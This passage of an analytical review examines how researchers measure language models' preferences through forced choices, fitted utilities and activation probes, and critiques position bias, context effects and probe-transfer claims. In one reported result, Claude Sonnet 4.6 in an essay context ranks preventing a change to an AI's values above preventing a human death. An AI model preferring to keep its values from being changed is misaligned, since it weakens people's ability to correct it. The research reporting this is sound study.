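If a model's utility gaps were all smaller than its threshold t, it would produce a hierarchy when forced to choose and stay completely neutral when allowed to. The forced choices would then reflect real but weak tendencies. On this interpretation, the experiment shows that the gaps are below t, but that limit means little until someone measures t.

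The neutral answers may instead be unrelated to the size of the gap. Developers train assistants to avoid ranking people by nationality, and a model might choose the middle of the scale whenever a question seems to ask for such a ranking. Using the same scale to compare unequal numbers of people, such as one person from one country against a thousand from another, would help to separate these explanations. A model with a threshold should leave the middle once the numbers differ enough, while a model that is avoiding the topic should stay there.

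### When rewording changes whether the model answers

The trolley problem asks whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, asked GPT-4o "Should I pull the lever?" and got "Yes" 14% of the time. When he asked whether pulling it was morally permissible, which is a different question, the figure was 99%. When he kept the original question but described the scenario in full, it was 100%. Listing "No" before "Yes" in the instructions made no difference. GPT-4o had refused or given no clear answer in 69% of the original runs, so the rewording mainly changed whether it answered. More worryingly, the same version of GPT-4o, given the same prompt and settings, had answered "Yes" 30% of the time nine days earlier. Its judgement was more stable when the dilemma involved pushing a man off a footbridge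 to stop the trolley, where it never answered "Yes" under any of the four wordings.

The critic of the 2025 study found the same instability in GPT-4o-mini. With the prompt unchanged, the model favoured the money by about 60% to 40% in some runs of the $30 question and saving the person by about 90% to 10% in others. Researchers who use models through a company's servers therefore need to rerun the original wording alongside the new one, or they may mistake a change on the server for an effect of the wording. Probing studies largely avoid this problem because they run fixed copies of open models.

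*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that researchers have overstated prompt sensitivity in general. Across twelve prompt templates, much of the variation came from rigid scoring that rejected correct answers when they were worded unexpectedly, and it fell substantially when another language model did the grading. This fits the trolley result, which depends heavily on how unclear answers are treated. It explains less about forced choices between A and B, because a single-letter answer is hard to misscore.

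### Does "always A" express indifference?

Mazeika and colleagues interpret answering "A" whichever order the options come in as indifference. They found that such answers become rarer in more capable models but don't disappear. In a sample of five low-confidence pairs for each model, GPT-4o leaned towards "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned strongly towards "B".

Their main evidence for this interpretation is that, across a wide range of models, utilities fitted to answers averaged over both orders predict held-out choices markedly better than utilities fitted without averaging. They consider this strong evidence that the models are indifferent on these pairs, because averaging turns a constant answer of "A" into an even split between the two options.

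To see whether the conclusion follows, it helps to separate the effect of an option's content from the effect of its position. In the simplest model, content contributes an amount c in favour of x, and appearing first contributes an amount b:

P(x when x is first) = Φ(c + b)

P(x when x is second) = Φ(c − b)

Suppose a model picks x 90% of the time when x comes first and 40% of the time when it comes second. The inverse of Φ, known as the probit, turns these probabilities into 1.28 and −0.25. Half their sum gives c, and half their difference gives b:

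c = (1.28 − 0.25) / 2 ≈ 0.51

b = (1.28 + 0.25) / 2 ≈ 0.77

Position therefore affects the choice about one and a half times as much as content does. The averaged figure, a 65% preference for x, looks like an ordinary mild preference. Without the position effect, the model would pick x about 70% of the time (Φ(0.51)).

This model isn't indifferent, yet averaging would improve the fit to its choices. If researchers ask the question only with x second, the model usually picks y, which wrongly suggests that it prefers y. Averaging over both orders favors x, whatever the size of the position effect, because the average of Φ(c + b) and Φ(c − b) exceeds 0.5 exactly when c is positive. Averaging also makes the held-out answers easier to predict, because a ranking of x and y can match the average but can't match the majority answer in both orders.

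Averaging over the order of the options removes a disturbance and so improves the fit, but the improvement doesn't show that the model was expressing indifference. The fit would improve in the same way for a model with definite preferences and a constant bias towards the first option.

A large position bias can even make a real preference look like indifference. With c = 0.5 and no position effect, the model would pick x 69% of the time. With b = 3, it picks x 99.98% of the time when x is first and 0.6% of the time when x is second. The average is 50.3%, so twenty answers would almost always split ten to ten.

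The critic's $30 question may be an example of averaging over the two orders understating a preference. GPT-4o-mini chose to save the person with a probability of 32% when that option came first and 99.999% when it came second. The average is a mild 66%. On the probit scale, the content of the options favours saving the person by 1.9, which corresponds to 97%, and being listed second adds 2.4. These estimates depend heavily on the 99.999% figure and should not be taken too literally. If that figure had been 99%, the preference without the position effect would have been 82%, still well above the average.

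### Evidence that could decide between bias and indifference

GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between a car and $3,000, but its choices were consistent at $1,000 and $10,000. This looks like indifference at an intermediate price. A constant position bias would produce the same pattern, because the model gives the same letter in both orders whenever the options' content affects its answer less than their position does.

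Intermediate amounts would be more informative. If GPT-4o is indifferent between the car and $3,000, a slightly larger sum should make it choose the money. If it still answered "A" in both orders at $2,000 and at $5,000, and we treated this as indifference, the car would be worth the same as each sum. The two sums would then be worth the same as each other, which is impossible for a model that prefers more money to less. The answers would instead point to a position bias, or to what Mazeika and colleagues call a preferential gap, where an agent has no settled preference between two things.

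Researchers could also check whether b depends on c. An ordinary bias should be the same size on the probit scale for every pair, whereas a convention for expressing indifference should apply only when c is close to zero. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence. It fits a separate position term to choices from mirrored menus, which show the same two options in both orders. Its measure of bias, like b, combines the estimated utility differences from the two orders, and the bias was concentrated on menus whose options were close in utility. This favours Mazeika and colleagues' account over a constant bias.

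However, a model that chooses by position between two close outcomes isn't necessarily indifferent between them. Position effects also appear on questions with correct answers, and *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) cites earlier work that attributes them to uncertainty between the leading candidates. Similarly, a model may choose by position when it can't tell which outcome is better, even if its other choices imply that one of them is.

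The "No preference" experiment is also hard to reconcile with the indifference account. GPT-4o chose the neutral answer for every pair of countries. If it was truly indifferent, and if an indifferent model repeats one answer when forced to choose, then averaging the forced ratings over both orders should have given every country about the same score. Instead, the averages formed a hierarchy. Either GPT-4o had weak preferences despite its neutral answers, or it doesn't simply repeat one answer when it is indifferent.

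The direction of the bias can also vary within a single model. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) finds mostly small order and label effects, except in gpt-5-mini, which favoured the first-listed option by 15.8 percentage points when it restated its answer openly, but the last-listed by 12.9 points in forced choices and 23.3 points in yes-or-no questions. If this bias is a convention for expressing indifference, the convention changes with the type of question.

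### Labels, positions and averages

When researchers swap two options and leave the labels in place, each option changes both its position and its letter, so a preference for the letter A looks identical to a preference for the first position. *GYROval* (2026) reviews a continuing dispute over which matters more, including one finding that the letter usually dominates and others that emphasise position. Swapping roughly cancels both effects, so the distinction matters little for a ranking. It matters more for predicting what will happen under new labels. If the labels are Red and Blue, a preference for the letter A should disappear, while a preference for the first position should remain. The 2025 label check compares utilities after averaging over both orders, so it can't detect either outcome.

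Order effects can look small in aggregate even when individual answers are unstable. *CCD-Bench* (2025) reports negligible position bias in nearly 37,000 choices by 17 models, each from a list of ten responses to a dilemma. Yet for some kinds of response, the models chose the version in first position about 15.5% of the time, compared with 10% for an even spread. *Off-Target Effects* tested a Korean model on questions about social bias that included an "unknown" option. With a single fixed order, the overall rate of "unknown" answers was off by only 0.21 percentage points, but the answers to 7.8% of the questions switched between "unknown" and a definite answer depending on the order of the options.

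For fitted utilities, averaging a position effect is much like adding noise. If the effect varied from one comparison to the next with variance b², the chance of picking x would be

Φ(c / √(1 + b²))

With c = 0.51 and b = 0.77, this gives about 66%, very close to the 65% from averaging the two orders. A constant position effect therefore shrinks all the smaller gaps by a similar factor and preserves their order, so it would have little effect on the fitted ranking or on a probe's correlation with the utilities. But if the effect is concentrated on close pairs, as the economic study suggests, it shrinks small gaps more than large ones, and a probe learns from utilities that understate how strongly the model distinguishes between similar options.

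Adding one parameter to the Thurstonian model would deal with the constant part of the effect:

P(x over y, with x first) = Φ((μx − μy + b) / √(σx² + σy²))

The fit would then estimate the position effect along with the utilities, instead of treating it as noise, but it would still assume that a single ranking lies behind the choices. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) casts doubt on this assumption. It covers every pair of items in four datasets, on subjects from populations to jokes, and controls for order, wording and labels. It reports that even with these controls, several orderings predict the models' choices better than one. A probe trained on a single set of utilities could only capture a compromise between those orderings.

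## Do the fitted utilities survive a change of question type or setting?

If a model's choices reflect several orderings of outcomes, the setting in which researchers ask may determine which one they find. In ordinary use, a model rarely gets a bare question about two states of the world. More often, a choice comes up while it is writing an article or advising someone. Changing the setting leaves the broad ranking of outcomes almost intact, but it reorders similar outcomes and substantially alters the exchange rates between them. Changing the type of question has less uniform effects. A model's measured preferences predict its advice very well but barely predict the quality of its work.

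### The same choice inside an article, an essay or a video script

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, use "deployment context" for the overall task a model is performing when it chooses. They placed forced choices inside four writing tasks: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video blog script. A line above the options names the task, and a line below them tells the model to reason within it. A neutral condition contains only the question. The model can write up to 768 tokens of reasoning before choosing A or B, whereas the 2025 study allowed only a letter. The five models tested are Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

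Their first experiment covers 15 countries and six traits. The models choose, for instance, which of two countries has "better vibes" or a higher life expectancy. For each model and trait, they tested whether the choices differed between pairs of contexts, and found a significant difference in 37% of 300 comparisons. The figure for Llama-3.3-70B alone was also 37%, compared with 10% when they paraphrased the question and 5% when they varied the temperature. A test at the 5% level gives about 5% false alarms when nothing has changed, so temperature had no visible effect.

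The two factual traits, democracy and life expectancy, produced significant differences in 31% of comparisons. A change in the model's answer about life expectancy isn't a change in preference, so some of the context effect probably comes from how the model answers questions in general.

The second experiment fits Thurstonian utilities to 50 outcomes in six domains: human life, money, animals, AI agency, world events and the model's own fate. Trhlik and colleagues asked about all 1,225 pairs, 20 times in each context, so their results don't depend on which pairs an algorithm selected. The more closely they looked at the rankings, the less stable the rankings were:

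| Compared across contexts | Average over the five models |
|---|---|
| Order of all 50 outcomes | Rank correlation of 0.96 |
| Order of the human-life outcomes | Rank correlation of 0.88, or 0.71 for the two contexts that differ most |
| Position of individual outcomes | 60.8% shift significantly between at least two contexts |
| Ratio between two utilities | Changes by a factor of 2.47 for the median pair |

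In the school essay, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other three contexts.

When the context changed, the average outcome moved 2.7 places in Llama-3.1-8B's ranking and 2.6 in Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Trhlik and colleagues nevertheless describe Llama as the least context-sensitive model and Claude as the most, because 12% of Llama's rank comparisons were significant and 33% of Claude's were. Llama's noisier answers probably made its movement harder to detect. The utility ratios fit their description better, changing by a median factor of 1.69 in Llama and 3.68 in Claude.

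The neutral condition differed from the others more than any context except Reddit did, so it was not a midpoint. This matters because the earlier studies fitted their utilities to questions with no added context and treated the result as the model's own ranking.

### What the factor of 2.47 measures

Because fitted utilities have no natural zero, Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero in every context. They then computed |μA/μB| for each pair of outcomes in each of the five contexts and divided the largest of the five values by the smallest. The result for the median pair, averaged over the models, is 2.47.

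The gap between the highest and lowest of five values is usually larger than the gap between two typical contexts. The study also reports the average change between two contexts, which is 1.55 times. The two figures reflect about the same spread. If the logarithm of the ratio varies normally between contexts with a standard deviation of 0.39, the expected gap in the logarithm is 0.91 between the highest and lowest of five values, a factor of about 2.5, and 0.44 between any two values, a factor of about 1.55.

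Some of that spread must be sampling noise, which would make the largest value exceed the smallest even if context had no effect. The main text doesn't report how much the ratios vary between repeat runs in the same context. For 5% of pairs the ratio changes by a factor of more than 38, but these extreme cases need particular caution because a small change in a utility close to zero can have that effect. For example, a move from 0.02 to 0.2 multiplies the ratio by ten but may hardly alter any choice.

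These ratios of utilities also differ from the exchange rates of the 2025 study, which are ratios of quantities. Trhlik and colleagues find that the ratio between the utilities of a human life and a large sum of money varies by a factor of 1.89 across contexts, and conclude that the monetary equivalent of a life can nearly double. That would follow if utility rose in proportion to money. If it rises with the logarithm of money, as in the 2025 curves, the change can be far larger. Suppose $1 has zero utility and a life has half the utility of $1 million. The life is then worth $1,000, because the logarithm of 1,000 is half that of a million. If the life had 1.89 times that utility, it would be worth about $470,000.

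### How a high correlation hides a large change

The exchange rates of Mazeika and colleagues can move by a similar factor while the overall ranking barely changes. Take the curve from the previous section, U(N) = a + k ln N, with k = 0.5, and suppose a new context raises a, the constant for one group, by 0.45. The exchange rate between this group and any other is multiplied by

exp(0.45 / 0.5) = exp(0.9) ≈ 2.5

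A shift of 0.45 is modest. If the noise in a comparison has a standard deviation of 1, a shift of this size raises the probability of preferring one outcome to another from 50% to 67%.

The effect on the correlation is smaller still. Suppose 50 outcomes have utilities with a standard deviation of 1, and each of the 14 about human life shifts by 0.45, seven up and seven down, regardless of its original utility. The old and new utilities still correlate at about 0.97, but the exchange rate between a group that rose and one that fell changes by a factor of exp(1.8), or about six.

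### Open questions and free answers

When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as the one about the museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time, and this share rose with model capability.

Whether 60% is a good score depends on the options. With ten unrelated candidates, a random answer would be right 10% of the time, so 60% would be impressive. But the best possible score may be well below 100%, because the model's choices are noisy even in the original format. If only two paintings are serious contenders and their utilities differ by 0.25 in units of noise, the fitted utility model predicts that the one with higher utility will win Φ(0.25), or 60%, of the time. A fairer test would compare how often the top option wins with how often the fitted utilities predict it should. The study's main text gives neither the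 predicted rate nor the chance level.

The small experiment *do llms have stable preferences* asked GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 which of two tasks they wanted to do, keeping the question the same but changing the reply format. The 12 tasks ranged from designing a deep-sea creature to engineering a lethal virus. In one version, the model replied in free text and another model identified its choice. In the other, a fixed output format forced it to pick. Each task's rating relative to the option of doing nothing had the same sign in both formats, but the sizes sometimes differed substantially.

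Refusals explain part of the difference. In free text, both models often declined to choose between two tasks they disfavoured, which left few answers for rating those tasks. However, the confidence intervals for some tasks didn't overlap between formats, so missing answers can't be the whole explanation. The free-text format also let the models reason for up to 1,000 tokens.

### General principles and particular cases

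Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which people report, and revealed preferences, which their choices imply. The distinction is awkward to apply to language models because every answer is text. Mazeika and colleagues call their forced choices stated preferences, while other researchers call a forced choice a revealed preference if it comes with a detailed scenario.

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared general principles with choices in particular cases. They wrote 23 yes-or-no questions about principles, with ten paraphrases of each, and paired every question with scenarios in which the model had to choose A or B. For a principle P, they measure the deviation as

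D = |Pr(P in the scenarios) − Pr(P when asked in general)|

The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. With a deviation of 0.371, a model that endorsed a principle in every paraphrase might follow it in about 63% of the scenarios. The abstract mentions four models, but the table of results covers only these two.

Some of this deviation comes from the questions themselves. One general question asks whether people put attractiveness above financial success when choosing a partner. The matching scenario tells the model that it is Peter, who earns $80,000, and asks which of two women he likes. The general question is about human behaviour, while the scenario casts the model as a character, so different answers aren't inconsistent. Another general question asks whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, but its scenario describes a car that must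 hit two people to spare five. Gu and colleagues show that a model's general statements are a poor guide to its particular choices, but they don't isolate the effect of question type, because the content changes too.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) kept the content more constant. They ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, for each of 24 models, once by asking the model to compare the values directly and once by scoring which values it favored in 3,000 moral dilemmas. When Llama-3.1-405B had to choose one option in both formats, its two rankings correlated at only about 0.2. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the direct comparisons also offered "Equal Preference" and "Depends" and the researchers discarded those answers.

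The models chose a neutral answer in 48% to 100% of direct comparisons, so many of the forced choices behind the direct ranking had been weak or arbitrary. But also offering neutral answers in the dilemmas pushed the correlation near zero or below for many models, because too few decisive choices remained to rank the values. Mahajan and colleagues conclude that the gap between stated and revealed preferences depends heavily on the answers a model is allowed to give. Anyone who reports low agreement between two formats would first need to rule out the answer options as the cause.

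### Advice and refusals

In all the tests so far, the model says what it would choose. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether preferences also show up when the model is helping somebody else. They measured the preferences of five unnamed frontier models from two companies over 72 entities that could receive a donation, using all 2,556 pairs. For 36 of the entities, they also asked each model for a complete ranking in a single reply, which correlated at 0.91 to 0.92 with the ranking from the pairs.

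In separate conversations, the models advised a user on donations, and their advice closely followed the preferences. The correlation was 0.94 to 0.98 when the user had to choose between two entities, and 0.80 to 0.91 when the user had $100,000 to divide among 36 entities. The paired version is a fairly mild change, because it shows the same two names and again asks for one of them. The prompt also acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences. Dividing money is a more demanding test, and the correlation there is lower but still high.

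Refusals followed the same pattern. Slama and colleagues needed more attempts to get a valid answer about less preferred entities, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. In three of the models, 51% to 61% of refusals about the least preferred entities gave as a reason that the decision was the user's own, compared with 96% to 99% for the most preferred.

### Do preferences affect how well a model works?

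Slama and colleagues then told the models that correct answers to reading-comprehension questions would win money for one of the entities. In two models, accuracy rose with preference for the entity (correlations of 0.55 and 0.64). Two others showed no significant relation, and in the fifth, accuracy tended to fall as preference rose. Even in the model with the strongest relation, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred entities to 89.5% for the most preferred.

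Longer tasks that required web searches, programming or hacking showed no significant effect, but these tests could only have detected a larger effect than the one in reading comprehension. For the general assistant tasks, each model made 1,325 attempts for its five favourite entities and 1,325 for its five least favourite. If about half the attempts succeed and they are independent, chance alone can produce differences of up to 4 points. However, *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in an agentic task depends on who receives the resulting donation. Persistence may change even when accuracy doesn't, because a model can give up early on a task it would have solved.

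Zhou and Ackerman ran a more sensitive test in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). They fitted utilities for seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition, where a sponsor would fund a given outcome if the entry won. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking. Three other models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was attached.

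The entry with the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the decided contests, indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. The judges could recognise better work, since entries produced with an added appeal to try hard won 76.8% of the time, with a reliable advantage in 25 of the 28 combinations.

One limitation is that three of the four outcome sets consisted of lives saved, so most comparisons were between two good causes. When Zhou and Ackerman attached a harmful cause to an entry, it won only 40.5% of the time against an entry with no cause. The models evidently give consequences some weight, but differences within a fitted ranking don't motivate them the way they would motivate a person with the same ranking.

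Economic games are a middle case because they involve choices with consequences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits preferences to models' answers to direct questions, then uses them to predict outcomes in the last round of a game, when the player has no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own payoff. Errors about the partner's payoff and the environment varied with the game and the model.

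### Reasoning before the answer

In an online discussion of the 2025 preprint by Mazeika and colleagues, its first author said that the team had new results in which reasoning before answering brought exchange rates "much closer to 1". The comment gives no figures, and the preprint's exchange-rate section does not compare answers with and without reasoning, so the result still needs to be confirmed. Some readers took the comment to mean that the unequal valuations disappear in models that reason, which is a stronger claim than the first author made.

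The claim is plausible because a model that reasons about a choice between one life and ten will probably mention the numbers, which should raise k. Doubling k would reduce a rate of 6 to about 2.4 even if the model still valued the groups differently.

However, reasoning doesn't make the utilities independent of the setting. The models in the deployment-context study reasoned before every choice, and Trhlik and colleagues report that the same qualitative patterns appeared when they allowed only a single token. Their results may even be a side effect of reasoning. If it brings the values of lives in different regions closer together, as Mazeika described, small contextual influences can easily reorder them, which would help explain why human life was among the least stable domains.

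### What this requires of a probe

When the model's choices differ between formats, a probe's predictions have to change too, as they must for a new persona. Because the probe's weights are fixed, its predictions can change only if the activations do. A probe that reads each option in a bare prompt gets the same activations whatever the model is writing, so its predictions can't change. The prompt would have to include the line about the Reddit post or the school essay before the option. Reasoning adds another difficulty, because a probe that reads the prompt has to predict where the reasoning will lead before the model has written any of it.

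The usual score, correlation with the new utilities, would barely drop if a probe failed to track a change of context. Suppose a probe correlates with the original utilities at 0.87, and the utilities in the new context correlate with the original ones at 0.96. If the probe's predictions don't change with the context at all, and its errors are unrelated to the context's effects, it will still correlate with the new utilities at about 0.87 × 0.96, or 0.84. The drop is only 0.03, so the probe would appear to transfer very well.

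A better test compares changes. For each outcome, subtract the utility in the neutral context from the utility in the new one, do the same with the probe's predictions, and correlate the two sets of differences. A probe that ignores the context predicts no change at all and fails outright. The difficulty is noise, since the differences are small and each contains the errors of two fits. If repeat fits in one context correlate at r₁ and fits in two contexts correlate at r₂, the share of the variance in the measured changes that is real is

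(r₁ − r₂) / (1 − r₂)

With r₁ = 0.98 and r₂ = 0.96, this equals one half, so even a perfect probe could reach a correlation of only about 0.71. The test therefore needs many more answers per pair than an ordinary fit. Trhlik and colleagues have released their choices and fitted utilities for every context, and the Llama and Qwen models they used have public weights, so another team could run the test without collecting the choices again.

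Whether a utility probe can predict a model's responses also depends on the type of question. Donation advice follows measured preferences so closely that a probe trained on forced choices should predict it well without being adapted. The quality of an essay doesn't vary with the fitted utility of the outcome attached to it, so even a perfect utility probe couldn't predict which essay is better.

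## Does a probe trained on some topics predict choices on others?

Probes trained on some topics largely do predict choices on others. Gilg and colleagues trained probes with a whole topic missing from the data, then tested them on that topic. The correlation with the model's utilities fell only from 0.867 to 0.834 on Gemma, and from 0.943 to 0.872 on Qwen. It is less clear whether the probe detects preference specifically, because it also separates true statements from false ones, even though no one had asked the model to choose between them.

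### A change of format inside the training

The 6,000 tasks are single user prompts from five public collections:

- **WildChat:** requests that real people sent to ChatGPT.
- **Alpaca:** short instructions and questions.
- **MATH:** competition mathematics.
- **BailBench:** harmful requests that tend to provoke refusals.
- **STRESS-TEST:** prompts that put a model's values in conflict or press it towards questionable compliance.

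The utilities come from a prompt that makes the model pick one of two tasks and do it, but the probe reads the model's activations on a prompt containing only one task. Every correlation in the paper therefore compares activations from one format with choices from another. These correlations show that activations for a single task contain information about the model's choices, but they aren't evidence of probe transfer in the strict sense, because the probe was trained on this same combination of formats.

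A commenter on *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* suspected that the probe might only detect which text is likely to appear in the answer. Oscar Gilg replied that the probe scores each task from its own prompt, so it can't compare two tasks. This addresses only part of the concern, because even with a single task, the activations at the end of the user's message help determine the reply, which is often a refusal if the task is harmful. A probe that detected an upcoming refusal would correctly rank harmful tasks near the bottom, even if it didn't detect anything like a preference.

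### Leaving out a topic

Gilg and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 sort the tasks into topics such as fiction, coding, mathematics and harmful requests. For each of 14 topics, they trained a probe on the other 13 and applied it to the one left out. They then pooled the predictions for all 14 topics and computed a single correlation.

On Gemma, the correlation drops so little from familiar to unfamiliar topics that other details of the experiment matter as much. At layer 32, the correlation is 0.825 in the paper's layer-by-layer results but up to 0.870 in its check of the ridge penalty, presumably on a different set of tasks. That gap is wider than the drop on unfamiliar topics.

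The drop in correlation understates how much the probe on Qwen loses when a topic is left out of training. A probe with correlation r leaves a share 1 − r² of the variance unexplained. Leaving a topic out raises this share from 25% to 30% on Gemma and more than doubles it on Qwen, from 11% to 24%. Much of Qwen's advantage on familiar topics must therefore have come from what the probe had learned about those topics.

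Pooling also mixes two abilities: placing a new topic at the right height relative to the others, and ranking the tasks within it. Suppose a share B of the variance in utilities lies between topics, the probe gets every topic's average right, and its predictions correlate with the utilities at r_w inside each topic. If the predictions are well calibrated, the pooled correlation r satisfies

r² = B + (1 − B) r_w²

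If half the variance in utility lies between topics (B = 0.5), a pooled correlation of 0.834 requires a within-topic correlation (r_w) of only 0.63. With B = 0.6, it requires 0.49. B may well be large, because Gemma strongly favours mathematics and fiction and strongly avoids harmful requests. The result is still not trivial, since a probe trained without mathematics has to place mathematics near the top. But the probe probably predicts Gemma's choice between two mathematics problems less well than 0.834 suggests.

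Some topics are also closely related. When harmful requests are left out, the training data still contain security and legal questions and attempts to manipulate the model, and Gemma tends to avoid safety-related tasks in general. The boundaries between topics are unclear too. Gilg and colleagues found that Claude and Google's Gemini chose the same main topic for 88.2% of the tasks where both had used a shared set of labels, so some tasks from a left-out topic probably stayed in the training data under another label.

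A low score on a topic can reflect poorly measured utilities instead of poor transfer. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* reports an example from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The probe reached a correlation of 0.915 on held-out tasks, but it predicted safety-related topics better when they were left out of the training data than when they were included. The paper attributes this to the model refusing about a third of the harmful and security-related requests, which made the fitted utilities for those topics noisy, so training on them made the probe less accurate.

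### How much can the text alone predict?

A probe could predict choices well on new topics without using anything specific to the model that makes the choices. A task's difficulty, tone and purpose may predict its utility in any topic, and a good description of the task would include them. The text-encoder baseline tests this possibility.

The earlier write-up used a very small encoder for this, with 22 million parameters. It also trained a probe on the base version of Gemma-3-27B, which Google had not yet trained to act as an assistant. All three probes predict the same utilities, those of the finished assistant:

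| Vectors the probe reads | Correlation on left-out topics | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Small text encoder | 0.35 | 12% |
| Base Gemma | 0.63 | 40% |
| Assistant Gemma | 0.82 | 67% |

The comparison with the small encoder shows only that Gemma's activations predict the choices better than a crude summary of the text does. One commenter called the encoder an unfair baseline and suggested Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which is several hundred times larger. Gilg agreed, tried it, and reported that it performed almost as well as the base model. Roughly half of the original gap between Gemma and the small encoder was therefore due to the encoder's weakness.

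The 2026 paper uses the larger encoder, and its chart shows the probe outperforming that encoder on correlation and pairwise accuracy for both Gemma and Qwen. The gap is wider when a topic is left out, which is the most useful part of this result. Many descriptive features predict utility only because of the topics that happen to be in the training data, and a probe that depends on them will do worse when the topic changes. The probes on Gemma and Qwen evidently depend on them less.

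The probe's advantage over the baseline doesn't necessarily measure preference. Gilg and colleagues point out that the encoder's probe is also trained on utilities and may find some evaluative features of its own, which would make the baseline too strict. But a 27-billion-parameter model may simply represent tasks in more detail than an 8-billion-parameter encoder, which would make the baseline too lenient.

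The base model helps with the second problem because it has the same size and architecture as the assistant and presumably understands the text about as well. It falls furthest behind the assistant on harmful requests, security and legal questions, sensitive creative writing, mathematics and coding. According to the write-up, developers concentrate their later training on these areas. We would expect this pattern if the later training created preferences and the probe reads them.

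However, the assistant's probe read a token at the start of the model's turn, while the base model's probe read the last token of the prompt. Gilg also conceded in the discussion that later training might merely teach a model to gather information at the boundary between turns. The same description of the task would then be easier to read there, and the assistant's probe would outperform the base model's without reading any preference.

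A commenter proposed a better control, which uses two models with different preferences. Write r(A→B) for the correlation when a probe reads model A's activations and predicts model B's utilities. If A merely describes tasks better, its activations should win on both targets:

r(A→A) > r(B→A) and r(A→B) > r(B→B)

If each model's activations contain information about its own preferences, each should win on its own:

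r(A→A) > r(B→A) and r(B→B) > r(A→B)

The difficulty is that language models tend to have similar preferences, as Gilg noted in reply, so the two models would need careful selection.

The base model's 0.63 also needs explaining, because a system that only continues text doesn't obviously have preferences. The write-up offers two explanations. The base model may already track what the character it is writing would value, and the assistant may reuse that mechanism. Alternatively, the base model may have learned descriptive features that correlate with value, much as a system could represent that an action leads to food without this representation guiding what it does.

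### Does one dataset or one direction carry the result?

A single collection could still account for most of the probe's success. BailBench and MATH each contain one distinctive kind of task, and Gemma has strong tendencies about both. Gilg and colleagues therefore refitted the probe, leaving out one collection at a time, and measured the cosine of the angle between each new weight vector and the original. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It ranged from 0.705 to 0.959, depending on which collection was left out.

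In a space of 5,376 dimensions, two random directions almost always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero, so even 0.705 is a strong similarity. If the probe mainly detected one dataset, removing that dataset should have changed the probe's direction much more. But a cosine of 0.705 is an angle of about 45 degrees, so at least one source considerably influences the direction.

The range is hard to interpret more precisely. Each refit shares most of its training data with the original, which keeps the cosine high, but it also has fewer tasks to learn from, which lowers the cosine. Refits on random subsets of the same size would separate the effect of losing a source from the effect of losing data. The cosine is also an imperfect measure of how similarly two probes predict. When comparing probes for different personas, Gilg and colleagues warn that two nearly perpendicular weight vectors can still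 produce similar predictions.

In a further test they removed the preference direction and looked for others that could replace it. They trained a probe on Gemma, scaled its weight vector w to length 1, and took that direction out of every activation vector:

x′ = x − (w · x) w

They then trained a new probe on what was left, removed its direction too, and repeated the process. The correlation barely changed on new tasks from familiar topics as they removed more directions, but it fell sharply on left-out topics after the first removal.

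A small example helps explain the steady score on familiar topics. Suppose the utility u has variance 1, and two entries of the activation vector, x₁ and x₂, each contain u plus independent noise, with noise variance 1 in x₁ and 4 in x₂. The best probe weights them in the ratio 4 to 1 and correlates with u at about 0.75. Removing its direction leaves only the combination x₁ − 4x₂, which equals −3u plus noise. With its sign reversed, this still correlates with u at 0.35. In a vector with thousands of entries, many such leftover signals can combine into a good prediction.

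The collapse on new topics is more informative. Gilg and colleagues conclude that the later directions depend on features tied to particular topics, and that only the first direction carries what the topics have in common. But their two scores are also calculated differently. The cross-topic score in this experiment averages the correlations within each left-out topic, while the other score pools all topics. A probe that could only recognise topics would do well on the pooled score and fail on the average. The later directions may only be recognising topics, which would fit the conclusion.

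The same detail strengthens the main result, because the collapse implies that the first direction ranked tasks within unfamiliar topics reasonably well. The pooled correlation of 0.834 can't establish this by itself. The second direction still follows the utilities of different personas almost as well as the first does, so it isn't just a topic detector.

### True and false statements

Gilg and colleagues also applied the probe to statements. They used about 500 true and 500 false claims from CREAK, a collection of commonsense facts, and kept only those that Gemma and Qwen both judged correctly three times out of three. True claims scored higher on average. They measure the separation with Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread within each group:

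d = (mean score of true claims − mean score of false claims) / standard deviation

The difference d between the mean scores of true and false claims, measured in standard deviations, was about 1.9 on Gemma and 1.27 on Qwen. If the scores in each group are normally distributed with the same spread, a randomly chosen true claim outscores a randomly chosen false one with probability Φ(d/√2), which is 91% for Gemma and 82% for Qwen.

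The probe's training labels had nothing to do with truth, so the separation could mean that it measures a general evaluation in which appealing tasks and true claims both count as good. Other work supports this interpretation. Gilg and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lu, Song and Wang, who found a single direction in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that controls the model's answers about value, sentiment and truth. The probes of Tang and colleagues also transferred between moral actions, emotions and the sizes of numbers.

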